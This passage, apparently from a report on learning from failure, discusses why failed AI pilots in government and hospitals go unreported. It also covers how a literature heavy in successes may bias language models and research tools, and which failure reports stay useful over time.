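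This criticism damages the launch study more, because the error makes organisations appear to learn from their own failures, which is what Madsen and Desai found. KC and colleagues found the opposite for surgeons' own failures, so the same error is unlikely to have produced that result. But the method also makes significance tests unreliable, and the finding about colleagues' failures was already of borderline significance. Bennett and Snyder did not rerun either study, and they accept that differences in the models may have reduced the problem.

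The critique won the journal's best paper award for 2026. Zenger (2026), in *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026*, quotes the judges' view that, without better methods, interviews and observation are more informative on this subject than large samples. Interview and observational studies mostly suggest that learning from failure is rare. Bennett and Snyder quote Amy Edmondson, who asked executives what share of their organisations' failures deserved blame. They usually answered 2% to 5%, but admitted that their organisations treated 70% to 90% as blameworthy. Edmondson concluded that many failures go unreported as a result.

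*Hidden failures* (Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach, 2020) also found, in five experiments with 1,238 participants, that people shared failures less readily than successes, even when the failures contained more information. *The Failure Gap* (Eskreis-Winkler, 2026) found that correcting people's picture of failure led managers to give new mothers longer paid leave and made educators less supportive of harsh punishments such as suspension.

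None of this research shows how much a published AI failure would help another organisation. Specific warnings probably have the best chance of helping. For example, Los Angeles airport agreed to change a runway marking after an alert from NASA. A hospital can act much more easily on a report that software omits medicines from long letters than on a report that a pilot was disappointing.

### Repeated work and one-sided evidence in AI

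Britain's Government Digital Service (GDS) reviewed a set of government AI projects in *What we learned from the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (2026) and acknowledged that departments repeatedly did similar work in parallel.

GDS doesn't attribute this to unreported failures, and better reporting couldn't have prevented all of it, since two departments that start at the same time have no results to share. But teams often met the same obstacles, such as unsuitable data, procurement rules, and difficulty showing early on that a tool was worthwhile. The first team to meet an obstacle could have warned the others. GDS doesn't estimate the wasted effort. It gives figures for two successes, including AI tools that have summarised more than 150,000 meetings in the probation service, but names no project that failed.

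A shortage of published failures has limited what researchers can study about AI in hospitals. In *Implementing AI in Hospitals to Achieve a Learning Health System*, Kamel Rahimi, Pienaar and colleagues (2024) searched for papers published between January 2010 and April 2022 to find out what helps or hinders hospitals in using AI. They screened more than 1,200 search results and kept 26 papers, 17 describing hospitals that had put AI into use and nine giving guidelines. They chose to include only successful cases, partly because so few accounts of failures existed.

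A study of 17 hospitals that had deployed AI successfully listed 28 factors as helpful, such as teams that combined doctors with data scientists, and 18 as barriers. Without failures for comparison, nobody can tell which of the 28 made a difference. Suppose 15 of the 17 hospitals had a mixed team. That would suggest mixed teams help if only two of 17 unsuccessful hospitals had one, but not if 15 did.

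The list of barriers is incomplete for a similar reason. Every hospital in the 17 case studies had overcome its barriers, so the studies could not include a problem that always stops a project. Kamel Rahimi and colleagues also rated 21 of the 26 papers as poor quality, so it is hard to learn even from the successes.

### AI models trained on published successes

The missing failures may also affect AI systems. Large language models learn mostly from existing text, and Lee argues that models trained on a literature with too few failures will overestimate how often things work. A hospital manager who asks one whether a tool is worth buying might then get an overly optimistic answer.

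This is plausible, but Lee doesn't test it. Lee instead proposes an experiment in which researchers describe 200 to 500 completed clinical trials to several models, without the results, and ask how likely each trial was to succeed. If Lee is right, the models will overestimate the chances of the trials that failed. The researchers would need to use trials that finished after the models were trained, because otherwise the results might be in the training data.

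Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, tries to measure the bias with the "null result gap", which is the share of hypotheses that a literature presents as successful minus the share that are true or hold up when someone repeats the study. If psychology papers present 92% of their hypotheses as successful and 36% hold up, the gap is 56 percentage points. Unpublished failures cause only part of this gap, because a published result can also fail to hold up through bad luck or poor methods.

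Chauhan's main concern is AI systems that carry out research by finding papers, summarising them and judging the resulting ideas. In Chauhan's example, these three steps exaggerate positive evidence by 40%, 30% and 20%, which multiplies to a factor of about 2.2 (1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2). Chauhan took the three figures loosely from related research, not from measurements of a working system. Chauhan also assumes that no step reduces the bias, but developers could design a system to search for failures.

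Chauhan also cites a more direct test, in which researchers had ChatGPT-4o mini assess the quality of 217 papers that had been retracted or raised other serious concerns. None of its 6,510 assessments mentioned the retractions or concerns. Newer models that search the web may do better, because journals publish retraction notices, but they can't look up a failed pilot that nobody reported.

AI could also make old failures much more useful. Lee argues that leaving failures in the file drawer used to make economic sense, because finding a relevant one could cost more than repeating the experiment. A language model can search a huge number of reports quickly, so a health service could use one to search all its hospitals' pilot reports for those about software it was considering, without waiting for a public registry. This would only work if staff had written something down, and the US Department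 of Veterans Affairs failed to do that after dropping its suicide-risk software.

Lee cites early evidence from chemistry in which adding failed reactions to a model's training data improved its predictions, which suggests that models can learn from failures too. Chemists have a standard way to describe reactions, but two hospitals may describe the same failed pilot quite differently. Chauhan therefore recommends storing null results in a common format that includes the hypothesis, the method, the size of the effect and its uncertainty. Lee also warns that a large number of careless failure reports could be worse than having none.

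### Which failures are worth reporting

Many failed pilots would teach outsiders very little even if reported. Schulze, Barlow and Angus point out in *Learning from Failed Innovation Experiments* that most of the evidence for learning from failure comes from fields where failures are rare and their causes are fairly clear. AI pilots fail often, and managers may not know whether to blame the model, the training or an old computer system. Schulze and colleagues think failures in such conditions might even harm later attempts. For instance, a hospital might reject good software because another hospital had installed it badly.

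Luck can also make results misleading. Stockholm School of Economics' *How can individuals, groups and organizations learn from failure?* (2020) describes a review by Kristina Dahlin and colleagues. They distinguish "spurious failures", where people did everything correctly but still got a bad result, from "spurious successes", where they did something wrong and got away with it. Spurious successes are probably more dangerous. A hospital that never checks its AI-drafted letters but hasn't yet harmed anyone may recommend its approach to others.

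A success can also be more informative than a failure. According to *Learning from Failure Is Like Learning from Unsolicited Advice*, this may happen when success is rare or requires many steps. A hospital that has made an AI tool work can describe every step, while a hospital that failed may have found only one thing that doesn't work.

AI results also go out of date quickly. The British government's Copilot evaluations came out five to ten months after the trials ended, and Microsoft can change the product at any time. A report of an old failure can put people off a system that has since improved, so it needs to give the model's version and the dates of the test. It should also leave out details that would help an attacker.

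How long a failure stays informative depends on its cause. Accuracy scores probably go out of date first, because a supplier can replace the model overnight. Problems with a hospital's records or purchasing rules can outlast several models. Failures caused by human behaviour may last longest. Users will probably keep misjudging how much time a tool saves them, as the programmers in METR's first trial did, and staff will probably keep checking less carefully after a long run of correct answers. Better models could make careless checking more common, because staff would see fewer mistakes.

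Mistakes in testing also stay relevant. The original Epic sepsis model looked more accurate than it was because some of its inputs reflected what doctors already suspected. A much more advanced model could get an inflated score in the same way.

Even a well-understood fault can return after many years. The Space Review describes how the loss of a Delta rocket in 1986 led the launch industry to inspect the wiring on its boosters, test how insulation wears, and develop special tools to prevent damage. Twelve years later, people had stopped applying that lesson, and the same type of simple wiring problem destroyed another rocket.

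A report on a failed AI pilot would stay useful for longer if it described the model's errors separately from how people used the model. A hospital reading the report in 2030 could ignore the accuracy scores and still learn why nurses had stopped checking its output.
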